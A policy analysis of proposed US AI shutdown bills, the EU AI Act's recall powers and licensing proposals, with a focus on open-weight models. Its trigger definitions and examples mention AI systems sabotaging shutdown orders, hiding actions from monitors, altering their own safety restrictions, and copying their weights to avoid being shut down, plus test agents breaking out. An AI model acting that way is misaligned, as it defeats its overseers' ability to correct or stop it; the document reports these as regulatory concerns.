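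Unlike SB 1047, the Kill Switch Act does not limit this duty to copies that the company controls. A covered company that hosts a model and also publishes its weights can shut down its own service but not the copies on other people's computers. The department could interpret the duty as covering only the company's own service, in which case publishing the weights would be lawful but the company could shut down only some of the copies. Or it could decide that a company that publishes its weights no longer has the required ability to shut the model down, which would amount to a ban on publication by the largest companies. A court would probably want clearer language from Congress before it accepted a ban, and the sponsors' press release does not mention open weights.

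### What triggers an order

The secretary may order a slowdown or shutdown only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Any of these events counts if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws):

- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it.
- Conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage.
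- Concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- Loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting unauthorized access to its own weights.

These thresholds are uneven. A model that hid one trivial action from a monitor would qualify even if it harmed nobody, while a model that testers found able to help build a weapon would not qualify until someone had used it and people had died, or one of the other events had happened. Lieu's office describes the power as covering systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", which is broader than the bill's text.

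Neither of the events behind the bill clearly qualifies. The attack on Hugging Face began during a test, and Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* notes that the bill's exclusion for testing would seem to exclude an identical event. Broadband Breakfast adds that the agent used a model OpenAI had not released, while the act covers only systems that a company offers to others. The sponsors could reply that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents broke out. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would also have a good argument that the exclusion applies.

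In June, officials acted because a partner had reportedly shown that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Nobody had reported deaths or large losses, and if the partner found the problem by testing, the Kill Switch Act's exclusion for testing would apply. The Act would therefore probably not have authorized the shutdown that its sponsors call awkward.

Loss of control also includes a case where a shutdown order might not work. A model with unauthorized access to its weights could copy them to computers outside the company. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, says in the press release that advanced models have tried this in controlled tests to avoid being shut down. The secretary could order the developer to stop its own servers, but the copy would keep running until someone found the machine it was on.

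### Preserving the weights

A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and telemetry, the automatic records of how the system ran. Investigators could then study what went wrong, and the company could restart the model if the secretary lifted the order. The order is therefore closer to a suspension than a recall. Thieves could still steal the preserved weights, and the bill sets no security standard for storing them.

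The company must also notify users where practicable and confirm to the secretary that it has complied. The department must then verify compliance by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review. Commerce's June letter to Anthropic did not provide for any such verification.

### Whom the FRONTIER Act covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) directs its emergency orders at whoever trained the model. Section 8 lets the commerce secretary act against any "frontier developer", meaning an entity that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. This power applies regardless of the developer's revenue, although only developers with higher revenue must publish a safety plan and hire outside auditors.

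The bill defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing weights fits this definition, so an order can apply to a developer that has never hosted anything.

It could also apply to some foreign developers, since the definition covers entities in "interstate or foreign commerce". If Kimi K3 took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, the Commerce Department could address an order to Moonshot, but it would have the same trouble enforcing the order that Italy's data protection authority had with DeepSeek.

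Releasing the weights of a model that a company has so far only hosted can also count as a "substantial modification" if the change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Commerce would have 180 days to write criteria for this. When the criteria apply, the developer must publish a report with its risk assessments and their results, but it can do so "before, or concurrently with" the release, so officials might learn of a danger only as the weights become available to download. In that case, a company that hosted a model first and released its weights later would have to publish a second report, but the release would not require a second decision by a regulator.

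### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Commerce may issue an emergency order when a developer's development, deployment or internal use of a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by helping with a biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological or cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. "Imminent" covers risks that are present or impending, so Commerce doesn't have to wait for an incident.

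The definition partly tests for marginal risk, because it excludes information that people can get in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer could therefore defend its model by showing that a textbook gives the same information, but not by showing that a rival's model does. In its own test of marginal risk, NTIA did consider rival models whose weights were already public.

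Another phrase in the same definition may allow that defense again. For weapons, the definition covers only "assistance that is not publicly available", so a developer could argue that help also available from a free Chinese model doesn't count. Anthropic made a similar argument in June when it showed that other models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. If courts accepted the developer's argument, each dangerous release would make it harder for Commerce to act against the next one.

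### Provisional and final orders

Commerce would normally begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination of danger. Commerce must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless it explains in writing why the danger is too urgent for that. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days.

The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and Commerce then has 30 days to hold one and decide. If the developer asks on the tenth day, the decision may come as late as day 40, which leaves Commerce five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. A final order requires a full written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and Commerce can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding based on current facts each time. Commerce cannot issue a second provisional order over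 the same conduct unless the facts have materially changed.

Each order must state the conditions for lifting it and, if the developer could remove the danger, how to do so. In June, Anthropic had no such list of conditions, and four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask for one. Commerce could also issue a narrower order that bars certain customers or uses, or allows a model only with specified safeguards, much as it restored access to Mythos 5 for approved organizations.

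This flexibility would be most useful before a developer publishes weights, because Commerce could let a company go on hosting a model but forbid it to release the file. But the 90-day limit suits a hosted model better than a planned publication. Commerce cannot renew a final order that has lapsed, and it needs materially different facts to issue a new provisional order. A new order would stop a hosted service again, but it could not recover weights that the developer uploaded during the lapse, however brief. To block a publication permanently, Commerce would have to prove an imminent danger again about four times a year.

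### Copies, compressed models and models trained on answers

Section 8 has separate rules for which models an order covers and whom it binds. Unless Commerce decides otherwise, an order covers any version made by modifying the named model's weights, including by further training, compression or merging with another model. It also covers models developed after the order and trained "in substantial part" on the named model's outputs, weights or internal representations, which includes models distilled from it. The regulator therefore doesn't have to decide how much retraining turns a banned model into a new one, or whether a merge of WizardLM-2 with another model still counts as WizardLM-2.

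The list of people an order binds is much shorter. It covers the developer, its affiliates and their successors, along with anyone else who knows about the order and "acts in concert or participation" with them in the activity it restricts. American courts use similar words for the people an injunction binds besides the parties.

The order would bind a cloud company that hosts the model under contract with the developer, once the company knew of it. It would not bind someone who downloaded the weights and runs them alone, because she is not acting in concert with anyone. If she compresses the model, her version is a covered model even though she is not a covered person. The rules on derivatives therefore mainly stop the developer from releasing the same model again under another name.

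Commerce might be able to send separate orders to people who retrain the model. The bill counts computing from both the original training run and later fine-tuning toward its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Under a broad reading, a startup that fine-tunes a published frontier model has itself trained a frontier model and become a frontier developer. The bill's phrase about changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" could support either a broad or a narrow reading. Even the broad reading would not cover a company that runs the weights unchanged, and Commerce would still have to find each startup.

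### The clause against other routes

Section 8 would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop such a restriction if it were imposed outside section 8, and courts could not read any other law as permitting such a restriction unless that law expressly mentioned section 8.

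This clause seems aimed at a repeat of the June letter, but it applies only when the catastrophic risk is at least a substantial part of the reason. Lutnick gave Anthropic no reason, and one of the rules he cited concerns foreign military intelligence. An official who wanted to use export law again could say the concern was foreign spies, and the developer would have to show otherwise.

The two bills could also conflict if Congress passed both as introduced. The Kill Switch Act does not mention section 8, so a company could argue that the homeland security secretary had no power to order a shutdown over an imminent catastrophic risk. The government might answer that the secretary's order is based on an incident that has already happened.

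### Appeals and penalties

| | Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders | Homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | Commerce secretary, after consulting a new under secretary for AI security |
| Explanation | Report to Congress | Written basis in the order; Congress gets a copy within 3 days; Commerce publishes final orders, with redactions |
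| Appeal to the department | Within 48 hours; if the secretary does not answer in 5 days, the appeal fails | Within 10 days; Commerce must show "adequate evidence" |
| Appeal to a court | Federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the order | Federal trial court in Washington, but only after a final order, except for constitutional claims |
| Expiry | None | 45 days, then 90 days at a time |
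| Fine for defying an order | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million a day |
| Prison | None | Up to 10 years for willful violations |

The FRONTIER Act is closer to the NRC's procedure at Peach Bottom, because it gives the developer a hearing after the order takes effect. But the developer could wait more than a month for a judge to look at the facts, because courts cannot review a provisional order unless the developer raises a constitutional claim. One likely claim is that an order against publishing weights is a prior restraint on speech.

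Under the Kill Switch Act, a company can go to court sooner, but an order stays in effect until the secretary or a court ends it. The fine of $20 million a day could be severe for a company just above the revenue threshold, because in 25 days it would equal about a year's revenue from the model. Other violations of the act carry fines of up to $2 million a day. Neither bill sets a fine for strangers who keep a copy of the model.

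### Published on Monday, dangerous by Friday

Suppose an American company releases a new model on Monday, offering it on its own service and publishing the weights. Training took 2 × 10²⁶ operations and cost $300 million. By Friday, 3,000 people have complete copies, and five cloud companies, none working with the developer, are renting the model out. That day, university researchers show that with a little retraining the model gives beginners real help in making a dangerous virus.

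Under the Kill Switch Act, the secretary probably can't do anything, because the company earned nothing from this model last year, the researchers made their discovery in a structured test, and nobody has been hurt. Even if the model had caused ten deaths and the company met the revenue condition, an order would shut down only the company's own service. The five cloud companies would be outside the act because none earned $500 million from the model last year.

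Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could issue a provisional order on Friday evening. The developer would have to close its service and delete its download page, and it could not release a compressed version on Saturday. The order would probably not bind the five cloud companies, because they took the weights without an arrangement with the developer, and it would not bind the 3,000 people with copies. All of them could still be running the model on Saturday, without the filters the developer used on its own service.

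Commerce would also have to learn of the danger. The bill gives developers 72 hours to report the theft of weights, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control or certain kinds of deception by a model. This requirement doesn't cover a finding that a model could be dangerous. The licensed auditors of the very largest developers must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to Commerce within 72 hours of identifying it. Otherwise, the researchers would have to alert Commerce themselves.

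If the researchers had tested the model a week earlier, Commerce could have used the FRONTIER Act to forbid publication while the company still held every copy. The Kill Switch Act would not have allowed this, because it requires an incident first. If the company had only hosted the model, Friday's order under the FRONTIER Act would have ended access for everyone outside the company.

### Where the bills stood on December 1, 2026

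Congress has passed neither bill. The Kill Switch Act is with the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wants a vote before the session ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill not passed by then must start again in the new Congress. House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-ranking post on November 18, so he will be better placed to push the bill next year.

On November 19 Trahan released a summary of her revisions to the FRONTIER Act, which would let states keep AI laws stronger than the federal one. The July text would bar states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. The full text of the revision is not yet public, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes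 and that Trahan may go ahead without him. The other changes the roundup mentions concern incident reports and systems that help build their own successors, not emergency orders. A state shutdown duty like SB 1047's might survive even the July text, because it doesn't clearly fall under transparency, audits or incident reporting.

Also on November 19, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of a third bill, the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, proposes "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The sponsors are still taking advice on the text, so it is too early to tell whom such an order would bind.

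Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarizes. Its thresholds are nearly the same as the FRONTIER Act's: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would need an order from a federal judge in Washington.

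A company that lost its best product for 18 days because of an unexplained letter has an interest in that requirement. It would also protect companies that a president disliked, a concern the Center for American Progress had about the June order. The requirement would add some delay, although perhaps not much. In 1979, one day after the government sued The Progressive, Judge Warren barred the magazine from publishing. A day or two in court would probably do little harm with a hosted model, but if the weights are already on a download page, people can make more copies each hour, and the judge's order won't reach them.

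Anthropic's position may be changing. On November 30, Dario Amodei published an outline that includes independent safety tests and government authority to block models that fail them, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. In September, Senate negotiators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were considering a similar power to block releases, which companies could challenge in federal court, according to a Reuters report cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). They were still discussing how much power the government would get.

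The American AI Security Act comes closest to a release license. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on November 10. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before its initial release and before deploying it with substantial modifications. The agency would have 30 days to review the model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before deploying it.

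Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, while Trump remains president. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects both parties to be interested in kill switches and safety rules but says the scope and timing of any law are uncertain.

The review deadline in Gottheimer's bill would matter most for open weights. If the government missed it, the developer could deploy the model. If the model were hosted, the agency could still finish its review, and Commerce could seek an emergency order if Congress had authorized such orders. But if the developer published the weights on the day the deadline passed, a late review could not take them back from people who had downloaded them.

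## The EU AI Act: the power to withdraw or recall a model

The European Union already has a version of the power that Congress is debating. Its AI Act, in force since August 1, 2024, appears to be the only law that expressly mentions recalling a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their products. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes a hybrid system in which the member states share enforcement with the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, through its AI Office.

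Under the Act, a developer can release one of these models in the EU without a license or other approval. The developer takes on duties when it does, and the Commission can later ask it to withdraw or recall the model.

### Definitions written for products

The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text of the Act's definitions, includes both withdrawal and recall. Withdrawal is any measure that aims to keep an AI system "in the supply chain" from "being made available on the market". Recall is any measure that aims at "the return to the provider or taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system that deployers already have. A deployer is a person or organization that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity.

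Withdrawal therefore has its usual meaning, but recall is broader under the Act because it can apply even when no customer holds a copy. When Anthropic cut off Fable 5's customers in June, that would probably have counted as a recall. Returning the product to the provider works for a faulty toaster but not for a file of weights, because the sender still has the file.

Both definitions depend on a measure's aim rather than its result, so a provider could carry out a recall in the Act's sense while most copies kept working. The wording at least lets the power apply to published weights, which nobody could recall if the definition required success.

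Both definitions also concern AI systems, which the Act distinguishes from models. Roughly, the model is the weights, and the system is a product that someone builds around them, such as a chatbot. The Commission can have a provider withdraw or recall "the model", but the Act does not define either word for models. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*, which marks the amendments of July 2026, shows no change to either definition. A court would probably apply them to models by analogy, but it would have to decide whether someone who has only downloaded a model's weights is a deployer.

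### From a question to a fine

Four articles, which the Commission publishes online as *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*, set out what it can do to a provider:

1. It can ask for the provider's documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so and demand access.
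3. It can request measures. The provider may have to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".
4. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.
5. It can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds information or access, or ignores a requested measure.

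A systemic risk is one that is specific to the most capable models and could significantly affect the EU market, for example through harm to public health or security. The Act presumes a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". A withdrawal or recall just has to meet the general condition that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". The text would therefore allow the Commission to request a recall without testing the model, though a court would probably want to see some evidence.

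Article 93 uses the word "request" rather than "order". The Future of Life Institute notes that the article contains no express duty to comply, and derives one from the provider's general duty to cooperate. This hardly matters for a company with money in Europe, because the Commission can fine it for refusing, by up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to answer. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

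The 21 days come from *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the detailed procedure. Under the regulation, access for an evaluation can include the weights and everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that the company cannot see what the evaluators try.

The regulation also lets the Commission act faster, by ordering interim measures before it opens proceedings. These can include keeping a model off the market. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act, meaning one that looks right at first sight. This is the closest European equivalent to a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, but it requires an apparent infringement as well as a danger. A provider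 might also challenge the power itself, because the articles on which the regulation mainly relies authorize detailed rules for evaluations and fines, whereas Article 93 only lets the Commission request measures.

### What has applied since August 2026

Providers have had duties under the Act since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, when it gained the powers to demand information, evaluate models, request a recall and impose fines. The procedural regulation followed on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

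The Commission does not appear to have announced a request to withdraw or recall any model by early October 2026, though it could make one without announcing it because Article 93 does not require publication. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical talks with companies as the "first tool of choice" and says the Commission may use its formal powers when talks are not enough. Most of the relevant providers have signed a voluntary code of practice, and the AI Office was already holding such talks before August.

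Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can push the Commission to act by complaining about the model's provider. A panel of independent scientists can also send the AI Office an alert by majority vote, and the Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. By comparison, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to act three days after Fable 5's launch.

The Act gives providers of models that reached the EU market before August 2, 2025, until August 2, 2027, to comply. Among open-weight models already in circulation, the extra time applies to DeepSeek's V3 but not to gpt-oss, which OpenAI published on August 5, 2025.

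### Open weights and modified models

*Article 53* of the EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under terms that let anyone use, change and share the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that they must not charge for the model, and that qualifying providers outside the EU do not need a representative there.

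Apache 2.0, the license on gpt-oss, would meet the condition on license terms. Kimi K3's license might not, because Moonshot requires large companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement.

The exemption does not apply if the model has systemic risk. Its provider must then meet all the ordinary duties, notify the European Commission, test the model against attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. Protecting the weights from theft has little purpose once anyone can download them, and a provider that discovers a new danger cannot change the copies. Yet in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission expects providers to keep assessing and reducing risks for as long as people use the model.

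The exemption also does not affect Article 93, which covers all providers. A provider could still be asked to recall a small open-source model that needs almost no paperwork.

Under the guidelines, all of a provider's later work on a model, including compression, merging and further training, counts as part of the same model. A provider therefore could not comply with a withdrawal request by publishing a compressed version under a new name.

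Someone who retrains another company's model becomes a provider only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The Commission set the threshold high so that ordinary adaptation would not bring regulatory duties. That is sensible for a company like Airbnb, which customizes Qwen to answer guests, but a modification that uses much less computing can still be dangerous. For a model that took 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold is about 1.3 × 10²⁵, while the House committees reported that anyone could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model for a few thousand dollars. Article 93 seems to leave the Commission with nobody to ask about the version that worries it most, because the person who altered the model would not be a provider and the original provider did not make the altered version.

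The Commission says it will enforce the Act according to the guidelines, but they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### One recall request, four holders

Suppose a Canadian company with an annual turnover of €1 billion publishes a model's weights under Apache 2.0 and also sells access to the model through its own service. An evaluation then finds that the model helps beginners make a dangerous virus. The Commission asks the company to withdraw and recall the model.

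| Who has the model | Does the request bind them? | What the Commission could enforce |
|---|---|---|
| The Canadian provider | Yes | An end to its service and downloads in the EU, with a fine of up to €30 million if it refuses |
| A hosting site with a copy of the file | No | Nothing under Article 93 |
| A German insurer running its own copy | No | Nothing under Article 93, though a national authority might act against a product the insurer built on the model |
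| A private user in Brazil | No | Nothing |

The provider's obligation concerns the EU market, so the provider could perhaps comply by blocking European visitors, as Defense Distributed blocks visitors in New Jersey. A recall would require more, such as telling customers to stop using the model and asking the public to delete the file. The provider could not legally compel anyone to do so, because it published the model under Apache 2.0. If the company had no business in Europe and ignored the fine, the Commission would have the same trouble that Italy's data protection authority had with DeepSeek. The provider of a model with systemic risk must appoint a representative in the EU, so officials would have someone to contact, but the representative has no control over the copies either.

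Article 93 applies only to providers, so it does not cover the hosting site. The Act also has a category of distributors, but it defines them as those who make an AI system available, and a page of weights is probably not a system. Article 93 would not cover a cloud company that rents out the model under its original name either, because a provider is someone who develops a model, or has one developed, and markets it under their own name.

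The insurer is a deployer, so the definition of recall covers it. But the Act requires the provider to carry out the recall and does not require the insurer to delete anything. The Brazilian uses the model privately outside the EU, so neither the definition nor the Act's territorial scope covers her.

Terms of use can also change who the provider is. According to the law firm Freshfields, if a developer outside the EU clearly excludes use there, a company that still builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the model's provider. The Commission could then send its request to a company that does business in Europe. But a developer could use the same rule to avoid the Act by forbidding European use on its download page, even if users ignored the ban.

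### An empty power or a useful one

*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels research organization CEPS, supports the view that the power is ineffective. It argues that the Act's rules apply well enough outside Europe but cannot stop a file from spreading through mirrors and torrents. It adds that investigations of DeepSeek in 13 jurisdictions showed how hard it is to enforce rules abroad.

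Its pessimistic scenario, published in June, was that an open model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos would appear within 18 months. If the House committees' account of Zhipu's model is right, one appeared in about three months.

One argument for the power is that a recall can be useful without reaching every copy if a few large companies account for much of the use. Political pressure alone led Cursor to consider phasing out Chinese models. A formal Commission finding that a model was dangerous would probably carry more weight with a European bank or insurer, even though the Commission's recall request would not bind it.

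Contracts can also help with a recall. If the Commission asked Moonshot to recall K3, Moonshot could end its agreements with the large companies that sell access to the model. The Canadian company in the example could not do this because it published under Apache 2.0. A recall request may therefore work better for a model with restrictive terms than for one released under a licence like Apache 2.0.

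The power looks useful against harms that grow with ordinary commercial use, such as a model giving bad medical advice or discriminating among loan applicants. It is nearly useless against a group that wants the model to build a weapon, and the recall could even suggest to that group that the model would suit its purpose. Even for commercial use, the power works mostly by persuasion, because Article 93 omits the companies that host and run other people's models. CEPS wants to give duties to distribution platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face, "the chokepoint the file actually passes through". As with K3, covering cloud companies would probably achieve more.

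CEPS also wants the AI Office to be able to test models' hacking abilities itself. It complains that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, spent weeks asking Anthropic for access to Mythos. Since August the Commission has been able to demand access to models on the EU market, but it still needs people who know what to test.

The Commission has a better chance of controlling a model before its weights are public. A provider must notify it within two weeks of knowing that training will pass 10²⁵ operations, which is often before training ends. If the provider then prepared to publish without assessing the risks, the Commission could order interim measures while the provider still held every copy. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code of practice also concentrates on safeguards before release, because misuse of open-weight models is hard to monitor afterward.

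Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on July 27, 2026, six days before the Commission's powers began, so K3 could not have been the first test of those powers. The Commission would also have needed evidence that Moonshot had broken the Act. If a provider has carefully assessed the risks and judged them acceptable, officials who disagree might struggle to show an infringement before the release date.

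## The National AI Charter proposal and China's registration rules: licensing companies or services

The EU lets developers release a model without permission but can act afterward. China requires companies to register many generative AI services before opening them to the public, and a member of the US Congress has proposed requiring every AI company to hold a federal charter. The Chinese and US designs apply to services and companies rather than models. A regulator that canceled permission would close a service or end a company's business, but copies of the weights would survive elsewhere.

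### Altman's proposal in 2023

Sam Altman testified on May 16, 2023, before the Senate subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. He proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and "can take that license away". He also wanted independent audits and safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself out of its developer's control. He asked the senators to spare smaller companies and open-source projects. Three weeks later, Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Meta about the LLaMA leak.

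OpenAI's main products were hosted, so an agency that canceled the company's license could have ended both its training runs and ChatGPT. The exemption for open-source projects would have been harder to maintain. A capability threshold set just above GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, would probably have covered the company's open-weight gpt-oss-120b by August 2025.

Altman's agency would have needed a new law. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memo written while President Biden's executive order on AI was in force, existing statutes could support only parts of a licensing system. The government might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to allocate scarce chips only to companies that met its licensing requirements. The memo describes this as unlikely because no president has used the allocation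 power since the Cold War. Export controls are more promising, but they generally exempt published software.

### Jayapal's charter

On October 1, 2026, Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, released an outline for a National AI Charter Act. According to her office's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), the charter would combine the constant supervision of national banks with the testing the government requires for nuclear materials and dangerous weapons. Companies that refuse the terms, break them or endanger the public would "get shut down".

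According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller ones. Every charter would need reapproval after ten years. Executives would certify their company's compliance each quarter under penalty of perjury, and government officials and certified nonprofits could test systems already in use. Oversight would therefore continue throughout the charter's term, with the ten-year review as a fallback.

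If Congress voted on whether OpenAI or Anthropic could operate, the decision would be political. Congress could favor some companies over others as easily as a president could, though it would at least have to vote in public.

The framework would also require developers to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before releasing them. For an open-weight model, this approval would matter far more than the charter.

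In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), Jayapal writes that companies could not deploy models that pose catastrophic risks, including any scenario in which AI could escape human control, help build weapons of mass destruction or "facilitate crime". Taken literally, the last condition would ban almost every chatbot, since a fraudster can use one to write letters. The authority would need to set a threshold, and would soon face the same arguments about marginal risk that Commerce faced over Fable 5.

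Companies would also have to maintain an emergency shutdown system that federal inspectors could trigger by direct order. The system would have the same limits as the orders in the Kill Switch and FRONTIER bills.

Many of the charter's terms have nothing to do with dangerous models. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, would need a union representative on its board, and could not use certain surveillance data. The ban on owning both might help a regulator, because every developer would then rent its computers from another company, and the regulator could order that company to cut the developer off. But the wide range of terms could make the regulator reluctant to revoke a charter. Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* calls losing one "essentially" a "corporate death penalty". A regulator would hesitate to cut off millions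 of customers over a broken pay rule, much as the NRC preferred fines and suspension to revocation at Peach Bottom.

The framework does not define "AI company". The term could cover only businesses that train models, or it could also include cloud companies that rent them out, sites that distribute the files, and firms like Airbnb that customize a Chinese model for their own use. If cloud companies needed charters, the authority could threaten to revoke the charters of those that offered a banned open-weight model. If only developers needed them, Meta could lose its charter while other companies went on selling access to LLaMA.

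Jayapal has not yet introduced the framework as a bill. It would need President Trump's signature, and he has publicly opposed legal restrictions on the industry.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a rival proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, it would require government authorization to develop or distribute certain advanced models, and approval before deployment. Companies that broke the law could lose their authorization, and the government could seize intellectual property and assets tied to the violation. Seizure would go further than Jayapal's charter if it covered weights. The bill would also allow prison sentences of up to 20 years, including for people outside the company who recklessly violate it. That might deter some people from sharing a forbidden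 model, but investigators would still have to find them.

### Regulating the largest developers

Jayapal's charter would cover every AI company. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would focus on the largest developers, identified by their annual spending on AI research or computing. They write that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that five to ten American firms produce them. They take no position on whether a law covering these companies should require a license.

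They argue that a model's training compute is a poor way to decide what to regulate. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which improved on earlier models largely through a different kind of training and by using more computing power for each answer. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at programming, but its training almost certainly used less than the usual threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

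Training compute is also hard to count. A developer may restart a failed run, use one model to write training data for another, or have an AI system design a more efficient successor. A statute would have to specify whether the compute for each of these counts, and companies would have a reason to keep their models just below the threshold. A threshold on the whole company's spending avoids most of these problems. It also lets the law cover conduct unrelated to any single model, such as how a company protects its research secrets or guards against sabotage by employees.

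A spending threshold has its own problems. A company could divide its work among affiliates, although a statute can count them together, as the Kill Switch Act does for revenue. Someone who strips the safeguards from a published model for a few thousand dollars would spend far too little to reach it. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not claim their approach covers every danger, and they would leave room for rules on models and uses. If a large developer's spending fell below the threshold, its duties could lapse while its most dangerous models still existed, unless the law kept those duties in force for as long as the developer held the weights.

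A draft bill in Congress combines tests of the company and the model. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the June draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who introduced the FRONTIER Act the next month. The draft's main duties would fall on companies that have at least $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a frontier model, which would include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A summary from Rep. Trahan's office lists model-weight security among the subjects that these companies' published safety plans must address. But a laboratory with billions from investors and nothing to sell would fall below the revenue threshold, although it would meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test.

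### China's registration of services

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on August 15, 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt.

Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* explains that registration is compulsory for services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people, which is broad enough to include a general chatbot. There are two routes:

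1. The provider of a service applies through its local cyberspace office and submits a safety assessment. If the application succeeds, the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, adds the service to its public list. This is called filing.
2. A company whose app simply calls a filed model, usually through a programming interface, registers the app with the local office.

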